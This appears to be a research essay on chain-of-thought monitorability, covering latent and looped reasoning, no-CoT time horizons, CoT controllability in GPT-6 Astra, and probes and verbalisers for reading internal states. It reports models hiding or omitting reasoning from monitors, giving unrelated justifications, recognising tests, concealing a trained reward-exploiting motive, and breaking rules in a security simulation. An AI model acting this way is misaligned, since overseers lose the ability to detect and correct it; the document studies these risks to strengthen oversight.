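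LOTUS weakens this protection for short, routine reasoning. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a developer can now remove a few lines of written arithmetic and get the answer in half the time, with a loss of about a point of accuracy. If the method works as well in larger models, a company serving millions of simple queries would have good reason to use it. Overseers would lose little on those queries, because the written steps were unlikely to reveal a plan. Monitoring matters most for long, exploratory reasoning, and no one has shown that a latent method can match written steps there.

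Developers could also combine written and hidden reasoning. A model could keep its long written chain and use a few loops over blank positions to compress the routine parts. With six loops and a final run, each hidden stretch would be about seven times as deep as an ordinary pass. That is far shallower than 1,000 continuous thoughts, but well above the twofold or threefold increase that Redwood Research considered possible for Astra. The output would still look like a chain of thought, with gaps wherever the developer had trained the model not to write.

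## How much large models now do without writing it down

Nearly all the experiments in the last three sections used small models, but monitors mostly read the reasoning of the largest ones. Those models have slowly got better at answering without written steps. GPT-6 Astra then did far better at this than its predecessor, and had much more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI changed several things when it built Astra, so we can't tell from the published tests how much looped layers contributed.

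### How researchers test for unwritten reasoning

The basic test is to give a model a question, forbid any written working, and check whether its immediate answer is right. Researchers call the ability to answer correctly this way no-CoT capability. Telling a model not to reason may not be enough, so Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also restricts the form of the output. On many of its questions, the model can produce only a single token.

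A model may still get the right answer from a remembered association, like the one between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. To rule this out, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

In tests for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt used questions that combine facts seldom found together. Here is one example: "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 31%. When questions required a third lookup, Gemini's accuracy fell by a little under half and Claude's by about three-quarters.

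Most of the facts in Greenblatt's tests probably appeared many times in the models' training data. When Balesni and colleagues trained GPT-4o on two invented facts, it couldn't combine them at all. Greenblatt's results show that large models can combine some familiar facts, but they don't show that the models can combine facts that were rare in training.

### Unwritten reasoning measured in minutes

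Researchers can rank maths problems by how long people take to solve them, which makes it easier to compare models over time. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time. In Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Greenblatt applied this measure to easy maths problems that models had to answer immediately. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American school competition. The estimates seemed roughly reasonable to him, though he would have preferred timings from real people.

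Ward and colleagues extended this work to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and to 43 sets of questions on subjects including maths, coding and general knowledge. They had human timings for some sets and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted a curve for each model, which can be written as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

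Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly accuracy falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of being right. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of three minutes would get about 73% of 90-second questions right and 27% of six-minute ones.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 167 to 691 days. The trend was roughly the same when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times or left out any single model.

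They also measured difficulty without human timings. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, tried each question eight times with written reasoning, and the measure was the fewest tokens it used in a successful attempt. GPT-5.5 could immediately answer half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This token count doubled every 437 days. A stronger model evidently didn't need much of the reasoning o3-mini wrote.

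Ward and colleagues think three minutes of reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or to judge whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it's enough for complex long-term plans, such as colluding with its copies. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, which they think would allow much more subversion.

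They call their estimates a lower bound on hidden reasoning, because reasoning models aren't used to answering immediately and because a model might learn to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text. But some of their questions test recall, so the horizon could overstate how much reasoning the models do.

Until GPT-5.5, the trend in what models could do without written reasoning was fairly reassuring for people who rely on monitoring. METR had earlier estimated a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning, about half the doubling time without it. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and most of the later progress came from written reasoning, which a monitor could read.

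### Astra's jump

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before Astra's release. On competition maths problems answered in a single forward pass, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, 8.6 times the 3.6 minutes of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the pace Ward and colleagues measured, an increase of this size would take more than three years.

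The two teams used different questions, so Astra hasn't necessarily passed the 25 minutes that Ward and colleagues projected for 2030. AISI also warns that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If Astra's training text included some of the competition problems and their answers, the model could have recalled answers it appeared to work out.

OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra, when prevented from reasoning before it answered, could do many more tasks than earlier models could. Some tasks required it to answer immediately with a number, so it couldn't do the working in its reply or with a tool. These results make it unlikely that contamination explains the whole jump, but they don't show how big the real improvement is.

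OpenAI has no plans to offer a version of Astra with reasoning turned off. The ability to do a task without writing out the reasoning still matters, because a model that has it may write very little even when it is allowed to write more.

### Control over the written reasoning

CoT controllability also changed in the same tests. It measures how far a model can alter its chain of thought when told to. A high score is bad for oversight because a model that can alter its chain of thought on request might also be able to alter it to mislead a monitor.

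Researchers measure controllability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. In each task, the model has to solve an ordinary problem while following an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to avoid certain relevant words or to write only in lower case.

This is an indirect measure. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* explains that deliberate evasion is hard to test because current models seem to have no reason to attempt it. Even a model that had a reason might fail to evade because it is unreliable or because it honestly reports what it is doing.

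The first results, from March 2026, were encouraging. Most of the models tested scored below 10% at following instructions about their chains of thought, although they were much better at following similar instructions about their final answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2 Thinking, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, flagged the mistake, and then used it four more times. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point.

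Six months later, Astra's scores were far higher. Long chains are harder to control than short ones, so OpenAI compared models on chains of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. AISI ran its own controllability test, which isn't directly comparable.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's test | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, AISI's test | – | 48% | 93% |
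| Maths horizon without written steps, AISI's test | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI found the same increase for all eight instruction types and all three question sets it reported. AISI found that Astra's control, like that of earlier models, weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

OpenAI also found that controllability rose together with no-CoT capability. In one example, it asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the instruction and then named a candidate in their reasoning. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. This suggests that the two rose together because a model that doesn't need its chain of thought for a question can fill it with whatever the instruction requires. The controllability score therefore partly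 measures unwritten reasoning.

But Astra was also better at controlling text that contained its working. On a physics problem, it wrote out the calculation in alternating upper and lower case, as instructed, and got the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved the problem but failed to alternate the case.

### How much a monitor can still learn

In OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The first model isn't told to hide anything, whereas controllability tests show what a model can do when told to. The monitor's question may be whether a hint the researchers added to a problem changed the answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

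OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which multiplies the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor detects by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most chain lengths. Most of the difference came from Astra writing shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

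It remained on two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these cases, OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change. This is a more serious problem for a monitor than a short chain of thought, because a plausible explanation gives no sign that anything is missing.

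A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. On some tests, this was because Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint more often. A monitor that saw everything, including the chain of thought, as OpenAI's deployed system does, still generally did worse with Astra. The improvement in the final answers therefore didn't make up for the less informative chain of thought.

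AISI found Astra's reasoning mostly understandable but more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Preliminary evidence suggested that the reasoning became harder to follow later in long tasks.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

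These results fit Korbak and colleagues' distinction between a model's need to write out its reasoning and its tendency to do so. OpenAI says that both seem to have declined in Astra. Its earlier study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its other tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It also said that a similar decline in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but didn't specify the limit.

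### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

One possible cause of the change is that Astra's base model, the model as it stands after pre-training, was simply better. OpenAI has since published a measure of how good its base models are. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, and lower values are better. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

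The formula takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averages these logarithms, and reverses the sign.

The table gives values that OpenAI and others have published, mostly as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The value for GPT-5.6 Sol is approximate because it comes from Microsoft, which measured 0.819 for its own MAI-2 on the same text and described that as close to Sol's. The last column converts each value into a typical probability for the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

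| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | 44% |
| Unnamed model that began solving open maths problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

Lower perplexity should bring more unwritten reasoning, because in pre-training the model has to predict every token in one forward pass, and the texts it learns from often skip steps. A document may give the birthday of Zinedine's friend without naming the friend, or state the result of a calculation without the working. A model that predicts such tokens better has either memorised more or learned to do more of the skipped steps internally.

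The dates partly fit this explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to written reasoning. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, shortly before Astra's jump.

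If OpenAI's models followed the trend that Ward and colleagues found, their time horizons would have doubled nearly three times between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while perplexity barely changed. That would mean something other than better prediction improved their unwritten reasoning.

Perplexity is also a crude measure for this purpose. It averages over all tokens, most of which don't require the model to combine facts, so a small change in the average could hide a large change on the few that do. Zvi mentions concerns that the early values may not account for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and that the flat stretch could be a measurement artefact, though he doubts it is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

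Jakub Pachocki, who published the figures, expects methods for checking alignment to get worse as models improve. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. If better prediction leads to more unwritten reasoning, such limits would address a cause that a limit on depth misses.

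### Whether looping caused the change

Pachocki did not specify in his September reply how Astra uses loops. Fortune (2026) reports that they make up only part of its architecture. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability.

That statement concerns only controllability, and OpenAI didn't say the same about the increase in what Astra can do without writing. If loops increased unwritten reasoning, and unwritten reasoning makes a chain of thought easier to control, architecture could still have contributed to controllability indirectly.

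In the research paper on which Ward and colleagues' article is based, each doubling of the time horizon across 35 open models went with either 1.3 times as many layers or 4.2 times as many parameters. Astra's increase in AISI's test amounts to 3.1 doublings, which would correspond to roughly 2.3 times as many layers (1.3^3.1) or 85 times as many parameters (4.2^3.1). The estimate for layers is within the twofold or threefold increase in depth that Redwood Research considered possible for Astra.

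Deeper models usually also have more parameters and often better training, and the comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of depth. Looping may therefore not be a sufficient explanation, even though the first figure suggests it is. Loops may also do less than the same number of new layers, as an earlier section discussed.

Reinforcement learning may also have contributed, although its effect varies. In the tests published in March, it cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. In Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The company is "fairly confident" that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the content of the chains directly. Even so, a reward for using fewer tokens could teach a model to leave steps out.

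*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI doesn't consider changes in its pre-training data. Recent text from the internet may contain many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' chains of thought, and a model could learn from these what a monitor looks for. This might help explain why Astra reveals less in its reasoning, but it is hard to see how such descriptions would help the model solve maths problems in one pass. Training examples that give answers with little or no working seem more likely to have helped with that. Developers increasingly use models to generate training text, and a model that writes terse solutions could pass the habit on to models trained on its output.

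OpenAI returned to the question in November 2026 with a study of how training had changed between GPT-5 and Astra. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers linked the decline in the transparency of models' reasoning to four factors: architecture, training methods, efforts to save computation, and greater capability. This seems to give architecture a larger role than OpenAI did in September, but Inc. Russia reports no effect sizes, so its account isn't enough to determine how much looping mattered.

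The researchers also warned that these abilities are indirect signs of risk, not proof of deception, because in some of their tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors. Astra improved on both controllability and evasion, but one model isn't enough to establish that the first caused the second.

Computing costs could reduce written reasoning even if nobody adopted a new architecture. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A company that answers millions of queries would save money by choosing the larger model, which would leave its monitors less reasoning to read.

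A direct test of looping would compare two models trained on the same data and with the same reinforcement learning, where only one loops its layers. Running Astra with fewer loops would be easier but less informative, since Huginn and Ouro both did much worse with one loop simply because they had learned to rely on more. The two models could be smaller than Astra, but the test would then miss any effect that appears only at large scale.

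### What a limit on depth would miss

Training can teach a model to use its layers better without changing its opaque serial depth, and this can greatly reduce how much reasoning the model writes down. Stepwise internalisation taught GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers without the 246 tokens of working, although the model still had only 12 layers.

Training data also matters in larger models. With the same layers, Llama 3 could often combine an invented fact with a familiar one, but it did no better than chance at combining two invented ones.

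Large models could probably get much better at combining facts without written steps, because they still fail many two-step questions that their layers could in principle handle. Even a strict limit on looping would leave developers free to make these improvements. They might do so without intending to weaken monitoring, since better data and shorter answers are ordinary commercial goals.

Tests of no-CoT capability would catch these changes because they measure what the trained model can do. Ward and colleagues suggest that companies track their models' time horizons without written reasoning. They say their tests are cheap to run, so a company could repeat them throughout training. If the horizon rose sharply while the depth stayed the same, the company would know to examine its data and rewards before training a larger model in the same way.

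## Whether overseers can recover what is no longer written

A company can test whether its model is able to work without a written chain of thought, but the test doesn't show what the model worked out on a particular occasion. To find that out, an overseer has to examine the vectors inside the network. Some researchers would move oversight to those vectors anyway, because they share Joshua Achiam's view that written reasoning is too fragile to be a backstop.

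### The case for reading internal states

Written reasoning was incomplete long before Astra. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The text can still be useful despite such omissions, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, whose work Exame also describes, found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them.

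Newer models can act without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought, some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI is now looking into activation monitoring, which reads a model's internal vectors as well as its text. In some tests, its later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to soon have little value where it matters, though he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

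A bolder argument is that models might be easier to oversee if they reasoned in vectors. Developers train a model's answers to be helpful and inoffensive. The same parameters produce the chain of thought, so traits trained into the answers can spread to the reasoning even if nobody grades it. A continuous thought looks nothing like an answer, so it may pick up fewer of these traits. One vector can also hold what would take a sentence to write, so an overseer with good tools might read a whole thought in one place instead of piecing it together from many words.

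Both parts of this argument are speculative. Coconut and CODI use the same parameters for their thoughts and their answers, so training on answers changes the thoughts too. A vector that combines several ideas may also be harder to interpret than a sentence. A direct test would train a latent model and one that writes out its reasoning heavily on their outputs, then compare how much an overseer could still learn from each. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) lists a version of this among the open questions: whether latent states would still reveal a model's behaviour after reinforcement learning. It also cites experiments in which optimisation defeated monitors that read internal states, so moving the monitor inside the network doesn't protect it from the effects of training.

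Overseers can also read the internal vectors of a model that writes out its reasoning. The fragility of written reasoning is therefore a good reason to build tools for reading internal states, but it justifies giving up written reasoning only if those tools work better on latent reasoning.

### Probes, the logit lens and verbalisers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors. To find out whether a model has identified Thierry as Zinedine's closest friend, they could collect vectors from many similar questions, label each according to whether the friend is Thierry, and fit

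p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model doesn't change. Probes take little compute to run, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for and need labelled examples of it.

The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. It treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it had come from the top, and applies the model's own last step:

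token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

The function "norm" rescales the vector, W is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Thierry" has the highest probability at the word "friend", the model has probably found the bridge entity. With looped models, researchers can stop after any loop and see what the model would have written at that point, as *Inside the Loop* (2026) does. But the lens returns only single tokens and misses anything the vector stores in a form the output step can't use.

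A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe a vector in sentences. It can express much more than a list of tokens, but like any language model it can make things up. The second network in SIM-CoT, which writes out a solution step for each continuous thought, is a narrow kind of verbaliser.

As with Patchscopes, finding information in a vector doesn't show that the model uses it, so researchers also have to change the vector or the prompt and check whether the result changes as expected.

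### Why a perfect score can be worthless

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of the behaviour higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima showed that probes with perfect scores had revealed nothing about a model's reasoning. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters on a task in which the input could leak information about the reward, then fitted a linear probe after every loop. The probes separated the cases perfectly, scoring 1 at every depth.

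Control probes did just as well, whether they read the model from before reinforcement learning or only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Even a single yes-or-no value for whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99.

The probes could succeed by detecting only that a leak is present. If a model exploits nearly every leak it receives, the examples that contain a leak are almost the same as the examples where the model exploits one, so detecting the leak is enough to score well. Such a probe would also flag a model that ignored the leak. An overseer needs to tell these two models apart, and a perfect score on this data gives no evidence that the probe can.

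Fatima recommends that every study of this kind include a probe on the input alone. The experiment covers one exploit in a tiny model, and Fatima names three kinds of exploit for which the loops should carry information of their own. The experiment is therefore a warning about method and doesn't show that looped models are unreadable.

Probes that separate successful from failed states can also do well by recognising where in a chain of thought a state came from, if success is more common at some points than at others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for this by shuffling the labels among states from the same position, training control probes on the shuffled labels, and subtracting the controls' AUROC from the real probes'. The average difference was 0.28 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.26 in a 7-billion-parameter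 Qwen model, so the real probes had detected more than position.

Low probe scores can also be misleading. In *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), probes on the looped part of a model barely distinguished valid solutions from ones with an altered answer, with an AUROC of about 0.55 at the first iteration and slightly less at the eighth. But the looped part receives only an average of the text and can't attend to individual words. A probe on the vectors that process the text might have done better.

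### Recovering arithmetic from continuous thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI models with six continuous thoughts each, but the models hardly needed them for logic puzzles. On the same puzzles, models that wrote their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps before their answers stopped changing. The Coconut and CODI models needed some of their thoughts on GSM8K, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read only those.

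One study applied the logit lens to each continuous thought and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. Carmen's puzzles, from the section on continuous thoughts, are a readable example. In a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, 3 and 10 appear near the top of the first list, and 30 ranks first in the next. Later lists include 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this for a whole test set with a search that works backwards from the answer. It looks for each number in the known solution and requires the inputs to a step to appear before its result. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, it found the standard solution for 54% of the problems the model got right. The figure rose to 65% when they accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when they also let the search take numbers from the question. The other three models mostly held results but not the numbers that went into them. The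 search found a full solution for 65% to 71% of their correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, and for only 8% to 17% when it couldn't.

With ten tokens for every thought, a search might find almost any solution by luck. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. Even taking the best of five, they found one only 2% to 8% of the time, so luck explains little of the result.

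An overseer usually doesn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that works without it. They take the highest-ranked whole number in each thought, list the calculations that could have produced it, and test them by editing the question. If the number is 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, it should change to 60 when the question is edited so that Carmen solves six crosswords instead of three. They run three such tests for each step.

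In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the method recovered a full chain of reasoning for 93% of correct answers if at least one of three tests had to succeed, and for 67% if all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that failure to recover a chain could be a sign that the answer is wrong. But the method works best when the model does what everyone expects, which is a drawback for oversight.

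The results are good evidence that these models solve simple sums in recognisable steps, possibly because both training methods learn from written solutions. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger, 1-billion-parameter Llama cut the share of recovered chains by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut but hardly changed CODI's results. The recovery method needs problems in which every number is different and fits in a single token, so it cannot be applied in this form to a plan. Only 460 test problems qualified.

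Models that combine stored facts can be harder to read. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter looped model on 200 entities and 10 relations, the same numbers that Kohli and colleagues used for their longer chains. The model answered nearly all of 340 new questions of up to ten hops. The logit lens never showed the intermediate entities, regardless of the number of loops or hops, at any stage of training that Lam-Muir checked. The final answer appeared abruptly, typically after four loops on ten-hop questions. An overseer using the lens would therefore have seen the answer but not the intermediate entities that led to it.

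Fu and colleagues could read the bridge entity in their looped models almost perfectly, so what can be read seems to depend on how a model learned. Lu and colleagues got inconsistent readings from Huginn, with the lens giving numbers at one layer and unrelated words at another. Lam-Muir's result covers one small model and one tool, and a trained probe might have found the missing entities.

Developers have some influence over whether overseers can recover unwritten steps. LOTUS is trained to predict the written solution from its internal vectors, so an overseer could probably read its steps by making the same prediction. This training also makes LOTUS more accurate, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep it. They would lose that reason if a later method did as well without it.

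### Monitoring written and latent reasoning with planted hints

Ferreira and colleagues tested something closer to an overseer's task, whether a monitor can tell why a model gave its answer. They added a hint to each problem, a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer. They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor had to detect this reliance from the hinted version alone.

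The researchers compared four versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2: one that answered immediately, one that wrote its steps, CODI, and CODI with SIM-CoT. Some versions rarely followed hints at first, so the researchers fine-tuned all four to follow them and saved copies that did so at different rates. The tasks were GSM8K and a set of commonsense questions.

The table shows the average AUROC of a probe applied to the vectors at the answer. For each task, the probe was trained on one dataset, and the "new" columns show its scores on another. The "same" columns are calculated by subtracting the reported changes from the "new" scores.

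| Model | Maths, same dataset | Maths, new dataset | Everyday questions, same dataset | Everyday questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In maths, the probe's performance hardly depended on how the model reasoned. On everyday questions, the probe did best with the model that didn't reason at all, and its performance fell almost to chance when it was tested on SIM-CoT with new data.

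In maths, written steps helped monitors that read text, because a hint often left a contradiction between the working and the answer. For example, the working might arrive at 50 while the answer was the hinted 60. The last step and the answer disagreed in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others. On everyday questions, a model can find plausible support for almost any answer, and only 26% of the hinted cases showed a comparable mismatch. When Ferreira and colleagues created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

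In maths, a monitor trained on the tokens that the logit lens produced from the latent models did about as well as one trained on written reasoning. On everyday questions, the tokens were mostly unreadable. SIM-CoT's own verbaliser didn't help in either task, and for everyday questions it wrote nearly the same uninformative phrase every time.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the kind of task and the monitor's access to internal states mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. The evidence supports them for this behaviour in small models, but a different form of Fatima's warning applies. Every hint was correct, so a model counted as relying on a hint only if it would have got the question wrong without it. A probe might therefore have learned to recognise questions too hard for the model. A text monitor given no reasoning at all still scored 0.87 on the new maths problems,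 which fits this explanation. Running the probe on the same questions without hints would show how much of its score came from recognising difficult questions.

A government institute or an outside auditor can read a chain of thought if the developer shares the text, but to use a probe they need access to the model's activations. Oversight that depended on probes would therefore make outsiders rely more on the developer.

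### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic has built verbalisers for its own large models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns a vector h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into a vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

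‖h − R(z)‖²

If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse, so the verbaliser learns to include it without anyone having to label what the vectors mean.

At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a vector from the middle of the network as input. The researchers therefore train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text before starting reinforcement learning. They measure progress by the share of the variation in the vectors that the reconstructions capture, where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means perfect recovery. This share was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and rose to 0.6 to 0.8 during reinforcement learning.

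The two copies could in principle invent a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But in some early runs without the summaries, the text turned to gibberish while reconstruction kept improving.

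Editing an explanation can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its internal state at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, turned both versions back into vectors, and pushed the model's state in the direction of the difference. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

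The method has also helped researchers trace a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to that language long before the model used it, as though the user were a foreign speaker. This led them to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated replies.

The results most relevant to oversight concern evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model has identified its situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and below 1% for real conversations.

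Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them indirectly. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, which should make a model less likely to recognise a test. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven. That supports using the figures to compare situations, but not as absolute rates. In a test where the model could attempt blackmail, the verbaliser's output showed less awareness than the model's own text. The researchers had sampled only 50 positions in each long response and seem to have missed the relevant ones.

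They also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit errors in the model that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor with the verbaliser identified the hidden motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, though it succeeded in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Success also depended on which layer the verbaliser read, because the output from a verbaliser for a later layer didn't mention the motive.

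Verbalisers invent details at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text the model had read, because claims about its reasoning can't be checked against any text. Verbalisers may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into a model.

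The verbaliser currently takes too much compute for routine use. It writes about 500 tokens for every vector, so explaining a response of 10,000 tokens would take 5 million tokens. An overseer therefore has to choose which vectors to examine, whereas a monitor can read a chain of thought in full. The Claude models in these tests also write out their reasoning, so the results don't show how well a verbaliser would describe a long series of continuous thoughts.

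### When written reasoning misleads a monitor

Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help it catch violations. The UK AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought, Exame reports, citing OpenAI's system card.

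The card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. A well-written justification may have persuaded the monitor that an action was acceptable. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process full chains of thought, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Exame doesn't give a false alarm rate, and a monitor that became more lenient overall would also have raised fewer false alarms.

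One result from one pair of models doesn't show that written reasoning generally harms monitoring. Exame mentions other tests in which the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone didn't. A developer could guard against this failure by having one monitor judge the actions before another reads the reasoning, so that a good explanation can't override the first monitor's warning.

Developers can also try to make the written reasoning more informative. Usman Anwar and colleagues do this with further training in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). One method rewards the model when its chain of thought helps a monitor judge its output correctly. The other needs no labelled examples and rewards chains of thought that carry more information about the output. They report that both methods made monitors more accurate.

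The first version needs cases where researchers already know what the model did, and a model might learn to satisfy that monitor. Either version could also make a model more likely to write out its reasoning without making the written steps necessary again, so an overseer still couldn't conclude much from a missing step.
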